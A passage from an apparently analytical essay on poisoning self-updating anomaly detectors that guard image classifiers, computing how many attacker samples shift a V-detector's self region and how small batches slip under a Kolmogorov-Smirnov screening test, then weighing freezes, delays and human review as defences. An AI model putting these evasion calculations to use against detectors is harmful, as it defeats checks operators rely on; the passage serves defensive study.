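| Within 0.1 of at least five self samples | 30 |
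| Within 0.1 of the mean of 1,000 stored points, with a random one dropped for each new one | about 6,000 |
| Within 0.1 of the mean of all points so far | about 402,000 |

Clean inputs that arrive during the attack pull a mean back towards its original position, but they don't remove the attacker's samples from V-detector's self set, where each one keeps its full effect until someone deletes it. However, a single mean describes self as one ball, which is too crude for data shaped like a ring or split into several clusters. Requiring five neighbours keeps most of V-detector's flexibility but only multiplies the attacker's work by five.

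The ranges in the input filter could drift in a similar way if the system recalculates them from its growing clean collection. In the earlier example, the margin was one standard deviation, or 0.6, and the upper limit was −0.4. An accepted image at −0.4 would become the new maximum and raise the upper limit to about 0.2. Another at 0.2 would raise it to about 0.8.

### The Kolmogorov-Smirnov safeguard

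Dasgupta and Gupta also use their Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to screen the inputs used for updates. If the recent inputs differ too much from all the inputs so far, the system leaves them out.

The paper gives the threshold of 1.22/√n as a limit on a probability, ρ, but it is the usual critical value for the distance D at a significance level of 10%. The equivalent threshold for a probability would be 0.10. At this significance level, the test raises a false alarm for about one in ten batches of clean inputs, and the system then learns nothing from those batches.

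With 400 recent inputs, the threshold is 1.22/20, or 0.061. Altering six of them changes the cumulative distribution by at most 6/400, or 0.015, at any point. That is about a quarter of the threshold, so the six inputs in the example could not trigger the test on their own.

Attack inputs could still trigger an alarm in a batch that was already unusual by chance. In the worst case, six attack inputs in one batch raise the chance of an alarm from 10% to about 36%. But the attack needs only one input per regeneration, and a single input in a batch of 400 raises the chance to at most about 13%. If an alarm occurs, the attacker loses one input and can resubmit it in the next batch.

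Dasgupta and Gupta want to vary the batch size so that attackers cannot predict it, but this does not help much. Six altered inputs could exceed the threshold by themselves only in a batch of 24 or fewer. They are easier to hide in larger batches, because their effect shrinks in proportion to 1/n and the threshold only in proportion to 1/√n. With 10,000 inputs, the threshold is 0.012 and the six inputs shift the distribution by at most 0.0006.

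The test also compares the distribution of a single number, such as a noise measurement, and Dasgupta and Gupta do not specify which number they use for an image. An attacker's inputs might be ordinary on that measure. The test may well detect a flood of similar queries, but contaminating self takes far fewer inputs.

### Freezing, delaying and reviewing updates

Defenders could respond by making the system learn more cautiously. But a detector that measures only distances cannot always distinguish a slow attack from a slow change in normal data, so any rule that slows the attacker also slows the system's adjustment to a new camera or a new style of email.

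The simplest option is to generate the detectors from a trusted set and never add to it. This keeps the boundary fixed, but false alarms increase as normal data change. If a new camera moves every clean image 0.05 further from its nearest trusted sample, a system with a self radius of 0.1 starts to reject the images that used to lie between 0.05 and 0.1 away. The user then needs a new trusted set. At 250 samples per class, a classifier with 1,000 classes would need 250,000 images. One person checking each image for ten seconds would need about 700 hours.

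A compromise is to let the system learn only near the trusted set. For example, it might add an accepted input to self only if the input lies within 0.2 of a trusted sample. With a self radius of 0.1, the self region could never extend further than 0.3 from the trusted data, so the target at 0.7 would stay outside it. Normal data that drifted beyond 0.3 would still trigger alarms, but smaller changes would not require a new trusted set.

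Delaying updates gives people time to notice an attack. If the system regenerates its detectors once a month, the six-step attack takes at least half a year. During that time, a user might report a suspicious account, and the operators could delete everything the account had submitted if they had recorded the source of each sample. But a delay doesn't help if nobody notices the attack, and it gives little protection against attacks that need only one or two steps. After a genuine change in the data, false alarms also continue until the next update.

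Human review is more promising against this kind of attack than against most. Koh and colleagues designed their poisons to pass automated checks but did not require them to look normal to an expert. Someone reviewing additions to the "0" class would probably notice an image halfway to a 3, even if it passed every detector. Reviewers would find it much harder to spot a mislabelled email that could plausibly belong to either class, and checking a medical image may take a specialist.

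People could review only the inputs near the edge of the self region, since only those can extend it much, and the system could add the rest automatically. If 1% of a million daily inputs were near the edge, reviewers would have 10,000 to check, or about 28 hours of work a day at ten seconds each. With high-dimensional data, the share near the edge would probably be much higher, because most new clean images are a long way from their nearest neighbour.
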